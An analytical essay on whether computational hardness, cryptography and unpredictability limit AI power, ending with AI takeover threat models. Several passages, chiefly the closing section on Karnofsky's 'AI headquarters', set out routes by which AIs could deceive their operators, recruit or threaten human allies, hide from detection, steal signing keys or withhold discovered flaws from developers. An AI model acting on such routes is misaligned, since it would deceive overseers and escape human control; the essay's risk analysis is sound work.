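Suppose a company has 20 workers and 20 jobs, and a table shows a 1 where a worker can do a job and a 0 where they can't. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. Calculating it directly means multiplying the 20 entries for each possible assignment and adding up about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant, which engineers use constantly, is the sum of the same products, but with a minus sign on half of them. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, and a computer can find the determinant with fewer than 3,000 multiplications.

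Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The best known general method takes about 20 million steps for 20 workers and about 10³² for 100. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial shortcut exists, or more formally that VP ≠ VNP. Roughly, VP is the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with polynomially many additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that contains VP and also includes the permanent.

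On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture, written by their models and checked in Lean. Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". P ≠ NP remains unproved, because an ordinary program can compare numbers, examine their digits and choose what to do next, as well as add and multiply.

The proof did not reduce what any AI could do. On 22 November, programmers had no fast exact method for computing the permanent, and nearly all experts already assumed they never would. Anyone who needed the answer for a large table was already using another approach.

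The two results do show how good AI has become at mathematical research. Myhrvold had expected the people who push forward the boundary of computationally hard problems to be safe from competition, but AI models have now moved that boundary themselves. Branwen also lists theorem proving among the tasks that are supposedly too hard for AI to do much better than people. Theorem proving is extremely hard in the worst case, but the models only had to prove particular theorems.

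## What can approximation get around, and what can it not?

An approximation method looks for a good enough answer instead of the best one. Accepting an answer a fraction of a percent worse than the best can save an enormous amount of computation. The travelling salesman problem is an especially good example because researchers can prove how close their routes come to the shortest.

### Routes through a million cities

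Between December 2024 and March 2025, researchers in Canada, Chile and Denmark found the shortest round trip on foot to 81,998 bars in South Korea. There are about 2 × 10^367,308 possible trips, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, but their program did not check every one. The researchers quote a Washington Post article that said a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, which is about right for a program that checks every route.

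The shortest trip takes 178 days. Within an hour of receiving the data, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a route less than four hours longer, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. He found the shortest route the next day, but nobody yet knew that it was the shortest. The whole project took about three months and would have taken a single processor core roughly 44 years, mostly to prove that no shorter route existed.

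The proof calculates a length that no round trip can be shorter than, without comparing routes. Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle 3 km by 4 km. Any round trip uses two roads at each town, and the two shortest roads there are 3 km and 4 km long, so the two it uses total at least 7 km. Adding 7 km for each of the four towns gives 28 km, but this counts each road twice, so every round trip is at least 14 km long. The trip around the edge is 14 km long, so it is the shortest.

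The real calculation uses the same idea with many more rules. It also allows impossible trips, in which half a salesman takes one road and half takes another, because allowing them makes the calculation much easier. Every real trip obeys the rules too, so none can be shorter than the calculated length.

The same method can show how close a route is to the shortest, even when nobody has found the shortest. The best known route through 1,904,711 places around the world is 7,515,756 km long. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports that no route can be shorter than 7,512,218 km, so the best known route is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest.

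| Problem | Number of stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korean bars | 81,998 | Shortest route |
| Points in a chip design | 85,900 | Shortest route |
| Stars, small catalogue | 109,399 | Shortest route |
| Places around the world | 1,904,711 | At most 0.0471% too long |
| Stars, medium catalogue | 2,079,471 | At most 0.00074% too long |
| Stars, large catalogue | 1,331,906,450 | At most 0.38% too long |

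The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes the chip design, which long held the record for an exact solution. The route through 109,399 stars has more stops, but one through 49,687 British pubs was much harder to solve, according to the university's *hyg109399*. The figures for the larger star catalogues come from the university's *3D Star TSPs*.

More effort eventually brings almost no improvement. Between October 2011 and June 2020, researchers shortened the world route by only 7.6 km, and even a superintelligence couldn't shorten the current route by more than 0.0471%. On a task like this, an AI can do very well without superintelligence, and superintelligence would give it hardly any advantage over a rival with ordinary software.

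### Protein folding

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids, and what it does depends largely on the shape the chain folds into. Ramez Naam, who argued that hardness would keep AI weak, mentioned protein folding as a problem with important cases that are exponentially difficult. In 1998 researchers proved that finding the most stable shape is NP-hard even in a standard simplified model, where the chain has only two kinds of link and lies on a grid.

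AlphaFold predicts most protein shapes well. In a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes the entrants hadn't seen, its median score was about 92 out of 100. The organisers considered a prediction that scored 90 roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold solves an easier problem than the one proved NP-hard, so its success doesn't contradict the proof. It predicts the shapes of natural proteins, which usually fold by themselves in well under an hour. A chain whose best shape was hard to find would probably get stuck in another shape, and evolution tends to discard proteins that don't fold reliably. AlphaFold could also learn from the many shapes biologists had already measured, because related species have similar proteins. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives and on those with no fixed shape.

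A hacker has a similar advantage. Companies design their networks for their own staff to use, not to be as hard as possible to understand. An intruder can therefore look for familiar patterns.

### How small advantages add up

Chess programs win without playing perfectly. A program looks some way ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and wins because its estimates are better than its opponent's. Working out exactly who can force a win on an n × n board takes exponential time in the worst case, and nobody knows whether either player can force a win from the starting position on the ordinary board.

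Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* calculates how much such an advantage is worth. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, reached a peak of 2882 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2016 a leading chess program, Komodo, had a rating of 3358, which is 476 points higher. From this lead, the Elo formula gives the program's expected score per game:

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

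A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If we ignore draws, the program wins about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches, because Carlsen would have to win at least three of the five. These figures are rough, since programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

A smaller advantage also adds up over enough games. A player who wins 55% of games wins 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. In business, a small saving can greatly increase profit. Branwen gives the example of shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of revenue. If such a company earns $100 and spends $97, cutting its costs by 2% raises its profit from $3 to almost $5.

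These examples help explain how an AI could overpower people without being far more intelligent than they are. But an advantage adds up like this only if the AI can recover when it loses. An AI hiding in a company's network might lose everything the first time someone noticed it. If it had a 99% chance of staying hidden each day, it would have less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year. By contrast, an AI that traded shares could make a fortune even if a much lower percentage of its trades succeeded.

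### When even a rough answer is hard

For some problems, no fast method can guarantee even a nearly correct answer unless P = NP. In 1997 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved this for 3-SAT.

Suppose a manager has 800 rules about who works on Sunday, each mentioning three people, and decides by tossing a coin for each person. A rule fails for only one of the eight possible results for its three people, so the coin tosses satisfy 700 rules on average, or 87.5% of them. A fast method can always satisfy at least that many. But Håstad's theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always satisfy even 88% of the rules, which is barely more than the coin tosses average, even when some plan would satisfy all of them.

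How hard it is to approximate the travelling salesman problem depends on the distances. If a direct trip between two cities is never longer than a detour, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the best. If the "distances" are ticket prices, a detour may be far cheaper than a direct trip. In that case, no fast method can guarantee a route that costs less than a thousand times the minimum, unless P = NP.

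These theorems are about what an algorithm can guarantee for every possible input. Christofides's algorithm guarantees only that its route is at most 50% longer than the shortest one, but the best known route through the world's cities and towns is within 0.0471% of the shortest. SAT solvers often satisfy every rule in engineering problems. Håstad's theorem would limit an AI only if the AI had to solve the unusual problems that are hard to approximate.

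### Is persuasion a hard problem?

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a choice of which facts to tell someone. The listener starts with some belief about a claim and updates it correctly after each fact. The persuader's problem is to decide whether any selection of facts would raise that belief above a chosen level.

Suppose a lawyer wants a jury to believe that a hotel thief was a guest. There are ten equally likely suspects, four guests and six members of staff. The lawyer knows three facts about the thief:

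- The thief was tall, which rules out one guest and three members of staff.
- The thief was left-handed, which rules out another guest and two more members of staff.
- The thief knew the alarm code, which rules out the other two guests and two members of staff, one of them short and the other right-handed.

| Facts the lawyer tells | Guests left | Staff left | Chance that a guest did it |
|---|---|---|---|
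| None | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Tall | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Left-handed | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Knew the code | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Tall and left-handed | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Tall and knew the code | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Left-handed and knew the code | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The lawyer should mention the thief's height and left-handedness but keep quiet about the alarm code. Checking any one selection of facts is easy, but the number of possible selections doubles with each extra fact, and a hundred facts give more than 10³⁰. The lawyer can't judge each fact separately, because one fact can change what another implies.

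Wojtowicz concluded that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but its solutions are easy to check. He thinks this helps explain why people accept arguments they would not have come up with on their own, even when all the facts are public.

*Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) showed that Wojtowicz's proof contained a mistake. Wojtowicz used cases in which the persuader wants the listener to be completely certain. Those cases are easy to solve if all the facts are true, because the persuader can tell the listener everything, and if that doesn't produce certainty, no smaller selection will. Grastien also gave a new proof that the general problem is NP-hard, so Wojtowicz's conclusion stands.

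Even near-best persuasion can be hard to compute. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) studied a related problem in which the persuader can only use evidence, and found that, unless P = NP, a fast algorithm may fall short of the best result by a factor that grows with the size of the problem.

None of this offers people much protection from a persuasive AI. The proofs concern the worst case, and Wojtowicz accepts that picking out favourable examples is sometimes easy. A conversation may also involve only a few important facts. Twenty facts allow about a million selections, which a computer could check almost immediately.

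Real persuaders can also lie, flatter, offer money or look for someone easier to convince, and the theorem covers none of these.

### Why a nearly correct key is useless

Cryptography protects information with problems that are easy for anyone who has a secret key and hard for everyone else. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. In a typical RSA key, that larger number is public and has more than 600 digits.

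In a small example of RSA encryption, a bank chooses the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. A customer who wants to send the bank the secret number 2 calculates 2³ and sends the result, 8. To decode it, the bank raises 8 to the power of its private key, 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 2.

The bank calculated its private key from the primes. It multiplied 5 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 40, then found a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40. Anyone who can factor 55 can do the same. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) explains this for RSA in general.

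An eavesdropper who tries 26 instead of 27 gets 14, and one who tries 28 gets 16. Neither result is the message or shows that the guess was close. A route planner can improve a route step by step because it can measure each change, but someone guessing keys usually gets no sign of progress.

Partial knowledge of a key can still help. In 1996 Don Coppersmith showed that anyone who knows the first half of one of the primes in an RSA key can quickly find the rest. Attackers sometimes get such information from a faulty device, but they can't guess it, because they can't tell when a guess is right.

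### Why security needs more than NP-hardness

A problem can be NP-hard even if its hard cases are very rare, but cryptography requires average-case hardness, meaning that nearly every problem its users generate is hard. Otherwise, a bank couldn't rely on the particular key it generated being hard to break.

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on the NP-complete problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. To let the owner decode messages, they had to generate lists with a hidden pattern. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to exploit that pattern, which made the system useless even though the general problem was as hard as ever.

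Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, even in the worst case. Most experts don't think it is NP-hard, so a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that RSA is secure. People trust RSA because mathematicians have tried for decades to find a fast way to factor large numbers, without success. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) argued in September that AI might overturn such assumptions by doing mathematics.

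Zhang considers whether to base cryptography on problems that no program can solve in general, such as the halting problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. These problems have the same weakness as NP-hard ones, because most individual cases can still be easy. For example, many programs obviously stop. Zhang presents the idea as a direction for research, and acknowledges that a particular key isn't secure just because the general problem is unsolvable.

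### Could hard problems fence AI in?

Adams proposes using hard problems to restrict AI. He models this on cryptography, where an attacker without the key has to solve a hard problem. He writes that serious people mostly aren't worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. He doesn't give a detailed design, and says he has no formula for turning cryptography into AI safety.

As a simple example, every circuit breaker in a power grid could be designed to ignore any command without a digital signature, which is a code that only someone with an engineer's private key can produce. This would work equally well against a stupid AI and a brilliant one, provided that neither could forge the signature or get the key.

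Adams's proposal, published in April 2026, faced a difficult test over the rest of the year. In July, Anthropic reported that AI had helped improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, the most common way to encrypt stored data. Zhang notes that neither attack endangered any system in use.

The later discoveries were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

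Outsiders therefore can't tell how practical an attack would be. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for cryptography. British officials confirmed the discovery but also saw no immediate threat.

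Forging the signatures that these systems produce would affect far more than private messages. A computer checks a signature before installing an update, so a forger might be able to make millions of computers install a harmful program. An AI could do this without superintelligence if it had enough mathematical skill to find the weakness and enough computing power to use it.

### Are the replacements safer?

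On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's most sensitive systems, urged the operators of those systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography. This relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, if engineers can build one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that being ready now depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

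Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. But those standards also rest on unproved assumptions. Several use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding even roughly the shortest step from one point to another seems to be hard. Since 1996, researchers have proved for some lattice systems that breaking a random key is about as hard as solving the hardest cases of this kind of approximation problem, but nobody has proved that those cases are hard.

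On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on certain lattices, separate from the secret findings. Shafi Goldwasser, who received the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography, wrote in Fortune that the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). It does not improve known attacks by ordinary computers or affect lattices without a special structure. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson also thinks there is no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the result (*Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, 2026).

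Goldwasser doesn't think the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. Systems become trustworthy by surviving attacks, so she welcomes AI as a way to find weak ones sooner and design better ones. She supports care in publishing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research, since no one can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could do the same. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

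Goldwasser is confident for a different reason than Adams. Adams expects a barrier made of hard problems to hold because complexity theory is so well established, while Goldwasser expects people to keep testing the barrier and replacing the parts that fail. Her approach works only if defenders find a weakness first and have time to act. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish replacing their own systems until the first half of 2027. The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decode it later, and replacing the encryption can't protect data they already have.

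An AI restricted by cryptographic signatures might be the first to find a flaw in them, and if it didn't tell its developers, they might never know to fix it. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that the AI would have to break both. They could also rely less on problems being hard to compute and more on limiting the number of attempts. If a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses at a random four-digit code, a thief has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, and greater intelligence doesn't improve those odds.

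### Going around the cipher

Most attackers never try to solve the mathematical problem that encryption relies on. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods linked to the NSA by Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks and other disclosures. The agency intercepted computers in the post and added hidden hardware. It tapped cables that carried companies' unencrypted data between data centres. It also collected private keys through court orders and break-ins, and exploited bugs in encryption software. Branwen concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important considerations in a system's security.

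In the AI attacks of 2026, basic methods or deception were also enough for most of the summer's accidental break-ins and for the Binance theft. Perfect cryptography would not have stopped an intruder who already had a valid password.

The power grid's signed commands would have the same weakness. An AI that couldn't forge a signature might steal the signing key from an engineer's laptop, find a bug in the breakers' software, or persuade an engineer to sign a command.

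## Does an unpredictable world limit what cleverness can achieve?

A plan can fail even if its author made no mistakes, because a supplier goes bankrupt, an ally changes sides, or heavy rain turns a battlefield to mud. If nobody can foresee such events, an AI trying to gain power can't either, so extra intelligence may help it less than one would expect.

### Chaos and forecast horizons

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions soon grow into large ones. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of 1 degree, the error doubles each day, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 8 degrees. The forecast is then useful for three days. Halving the initial error to half a degree makes it useful for four days, so twice the accuracy buys only one more day. In general, the number of useful days is

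log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error)

Instruments a thousand times as accurate would add about ten days, and instruments a million times as accurate would add about twenty.

Even perfect instruments wouldn't make everything predictable. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that quantum physics leaves some uncertainty about the positions of atoms, and that in a chaotic system this can make the motion of visible objects unpredictable surprisingly soon. Some abilities therefore have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. But the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

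### Barak and Edelman on long-range plans

Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay applies this idea to business and politics. They use "chaotic" loosely, since nobody has shown that errors in forecasts about companies or countries double at a steady rate.

They distinguish goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because an engineer can test the design before anyone builds the bridge. Making a company dominant within ten years is a long-term goal because nobody can be confident in the strategy until the company has followed it. Taking over the world would also be a long-term goal, and might involve building up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and hiding laboratories.

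Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will far surpass people in many fields and that some AIs will have long-term goals. They argue that a takeover would also require AIs with long-term goals to be much more powerful than all others in several important fields. Otherwise, people could defend themselves using AIs with only short-term goals. The AIs attempting a takeover would be competing against future people who have excellent AI programmers, engineers and security tools.

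Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term AIs would have such an advantage, mainly because events are harder to predict the further ahead they are. A supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but for a day three months away, the seasonal average is about as good as any forecast. They expect the same in economics and politics, where many unpredictable people react to one another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock advises forecasters to avoid both questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can. Extra intelligence helps most with the questions in between. Barak and Edelman see the Swedish test scores, in which doctors did better than chief executives, as a sign that intelligence helps less with long-range decisions.

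Skill at long tasks is also hard to train. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. If every step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will complete a 10-step task about a third of the time. It will complete a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts, so it will hardly ever receive a reward to learn from.

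Finally, people might be able to extract the useful skills from a long-term AI without its goals, or get it to explain its plans. Understanding an idea is usually easier than discovering it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to develop.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, a strategy people can understand and check. An AI chief executive might have a strategy too complicated to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen after calculating thousands of continuations. The board would have to follow it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in a world much less predictable than chess, so they expect an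 AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

### How well has the argument held up?

The point about training has become much less convincing since 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Models can now work on one task for many hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's test network. However, that task was still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because a computer could check whether the model had succeeded.

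The essay's division of jobs is also too neat. A commenter points out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman eventually completed the proof. Many politicians, by contrast, think mainly about the next election.

A bigger problem is that gaining power may not require a long-range plan. A company can dominate the phone market by making a slightly better phone every year, without knowing what phones will look like in twenty years. An AI might similarly earn money, run more copies of itself and take opportunities as they arise. It could check the result of each step before taking the next, so the skills that Barak and Edelman expect AI to have would be enough.

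Their argument is stronger as a reason to expect a close contest. If people have AIs on their side that are equally good at engineering and hacking, a rebellious AI can't count on being better at each step. But this assumes that people can trust those AIs and act on their advice in time.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with different tasks. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes. He lists five things that can limit its value:

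- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data: particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity: even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three stars pulling on one another, only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
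- Human constraints: laws, habits and governments can slow down or block a technology that works.
- Physical laws: nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei thinks intelligent agents can find ways around many of these limits over time. Physicists who lack data can design a larger particle accelerator, and biologists can develop experiments that don't need live animals. He doesn't think even millions of AI geniuses could do this within seconds or days.

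He expects large returns to intelligence in biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, discoveries this important could happen at least ten times as often.

Unpredictability is therefore only one of several limits, and it hardly affects some routes to power. An AI looking for a flaw in a program, for example, doesn't have to predict the economy. Human constraints would restrain a hostile AI less than the law-abiding one Amodei mainly has in mind, unless people could enforce them.

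Chollet suggests that intelligence has an upper limit. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder", which makes less difference as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. According to Asia Times, he doesn't think clever people have quite reached the limit, and he expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed.

### Steering, reacting and trying many plans

A person can balance a broom on their palm without being able to predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, because they can watch it and keep moving their hand. An AI might likewise steer events it couldn't predict.

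Speed is especially valuable when errors grow quickly. An error that doubles each day is twice its original size after one day and 1,024 times its original size after ten. Correcting it after one day instead of ten therefore makes the problem about 500 times smaller, while measuring ten times as accurately extends the forecast by only about three days.

Steering a chaotic system can even take less effort, because a small push can have a large effect. In the 1980s NASA engineers used the gravity of the Earth and the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet with very little fuel. Small early changes to its path led to large changes later.

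The engineers could do this because they controlled the satellite's thrusters and nobody was trying to push it elsewhere. An AI would need access to something that influenced events, and its opponents would be trying to influence them too. Reacting quickly also helps less when other people take a long time to make the next move. An AI can respond to a court's decision within a second, but it may still wait months for the appeal.

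An AI could also try many plans at once. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage over people. It may not need to know in advance which one will work. If each plan has a 1% chance of success and the plans are independent, 300 plans have a 95% chance of at least one success. Investors in new companies rely on the same principle when they fund many companies at once.

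However, an AI that is caught trying to seize power may not get another chance, and plans made by copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason.

### How well can AI forecast?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't forecast political events such as elections much better than trained people, especially teams of people with simple tools. They think trained people are already close to the best possible accuracy, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, but the researchers in those experiments didn't ask anyone to make a serious sacrifice.

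Forecasting has had more direct tests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead in points is

100 × ln(professionals' probability ÷ bots' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

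| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

A lead of 20 points means that when the bots gave the right outcome a probability of 50%, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, they would have given it 50.1%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time.

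In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did.

AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, taking the top two places in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won the cup before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says he now thinks AI is close to human performance, though he didn't a year earlier.

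Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several AI systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

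Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the test includes questions a sports database can settle, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It also suspects that AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts.

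Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price they were given, after allowing for luck. The superforecasters' median forecast and one AI system came close. Market prices may already reflect nearly everything anyone can know about these questions, or the forecasters may have relied on them too much.

### Forecasting the effects of a plan

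An AI seeking power would need to predict what would happen if it took a given action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls this conditional forecasting and says that AI hasn't yet been proven to do it well. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

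Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of an action. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The Democrats may win because the economy is already bad, so their victory needn't be the cause of the worse economy. An AI that mistook this kind of correlation for causation could choose a plan that did nothing or made its position worse.

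AI can make more forecasts than people can. A team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer one question. If a plan depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations to consider. Alexander thinks it would be crazy to ask people to forecast them all, but an AI could do it for a little more money. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

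### Has forecasting reached its ceiling?

AI that forecasts as well as the best people may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or it may be about to overtake them. In the same way, a teenager who is now as tall as their parents may have stopped growing or may grow another ten centimetres.

The Metaculus results contain a slight hint of a ceiling. The professionals' lead over the bots fell by almost 19 points in about nine months, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. At that rate, the bots would have been about 7 points ahead by the summer, but they were only level. But Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way for the summer result. The earlier results are uncertain too, so one season isn't enough to show that progress has stopped.

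Even without chaos, AI might level off near human performance if it forecasts mainly by combining what people have written, because it may repeat their mistakes. Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, that year, and AI then solved one. Unlikely events sometimes happen, but forecasters who keep making errors in the same direction can do better by correcting for them, so neither people nor AI seem to have reached the limit of how well AI progress can be predicted.

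If the bots beat the professionals by a clear margin for several seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong. If new models became much better at mathematics and programming but went years without forecasting any better than old ones, a ceiling on forecasting accuracy would be more likely. Researchers should compare the models with one another as well as with people, since people may improve too.

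They could also compare forecasters' results on short-range and long-range questions. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that a better forecaster's lead should shrink as the questions reach further into the future. Metaculus's questions are usually answered within months, so they provide little evidence about plans that take ten years.

Researchers can measure the limit on forecasting directly in a game. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing conditional and causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay the game from a saved position as often as they like. If one side wins 700 of 1,000 games from the same position, its chance of winning is about 70%, and nobody who knows only the position can do much better than forecasting 70%. Real history can't be replayed and is much more complex, but researchers could at least find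 out whether the best forecasters are close to the limit in the game.

### What a ceiling would mean for the danger

Suppose human-level AI brings a 2% chance of catastrophe and superintelligence would add another 8 percentage points. Human-level AI then accounts for a fifth of the total danger. If limits on foresight meant that superintelligence added only 1 point, the total would fall from 10% to 3% and human-level AI would account for two thirds of it, but the danger from human-level AI would still be 2%.

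If unpredictability limited how far ahead an AI could see, other advantages would matter more. An AI that can't see further ahead than its opponents could still react faster, make more attempts and control more money or machinery. Human-level AI could have all of these advantages, so limits on foresight don't make it safe.

Even if AI never forecasts elections better than people do, superintelligence could still add a great deal in fields where success doesn't depend on predicting society. A superintelligent AI might be good enough at mathematics to break a cipher that human-level AI couldn't, or good enough at engineering to design a better weapon.

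## What stands in the way of an AI no more capable than people?

A human-level AI would face opponents as capable as itself, who could try to switch it off or use their own AI against it. A superintelligence, by contrast, might find a way around any defence people could build.

### Switching it off

An AI runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all three. If a power company cut off a data centre, the computers would stop when the backup generators ran out of fuel. Chips also wear out, and making new ones takes thousands of specialised suppliers. Robots can't yet do this work without people.

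Karnofsky concedes part of this in his Cold Takes essay. If everyone realised that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers and build equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

- AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy land. Because the property would legally belong to people, the authorities might not notice anything wrong.
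- AIs could deceive the company that runs them, so that they seemed to be hard at work while they used its computers for their own purposes.
- If AIs already operated drones and other weapons, they could defend some territory, or make a deal with a government that would protect them.

Karnofsky adds that a headquarters would not have to be invulnerable. Many small countries survive beside much stronger ones because attacking them would not be worth it. AIs could also spread themselves over several sites, so people could never be sure they had found them all.

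An AI would find it hard to hide a large data centre completely. A hundred thousand advanced chips need roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling, which is about as much as 100,000 American homes use. The power company would know about such a customer, but it supplies other data centres too and would have no reason to ask what the computers were doing.

One critic thinks Karnofsky's scenario moves too quickly from research to power. A company that invents a product still has to build it, test it, get it approved and sell it, which takes time and a lot of contact with people. Hundreds of millions of new workers would also be hard to organise. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly got a million more staff would hardly know what to do with them. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible, and thinks it wouldn't require so many workers.

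The critic mainly objects that the scenario leaves out politics. If the United States and China both saw human-level AI as a matter of survival, they might move the research to guarded government sites with their own power supplies, built to withstand missiles. An AI that turned against its owners there would already have a headquarters. But rival states would watch those sites closely and might be prepared to attack them.

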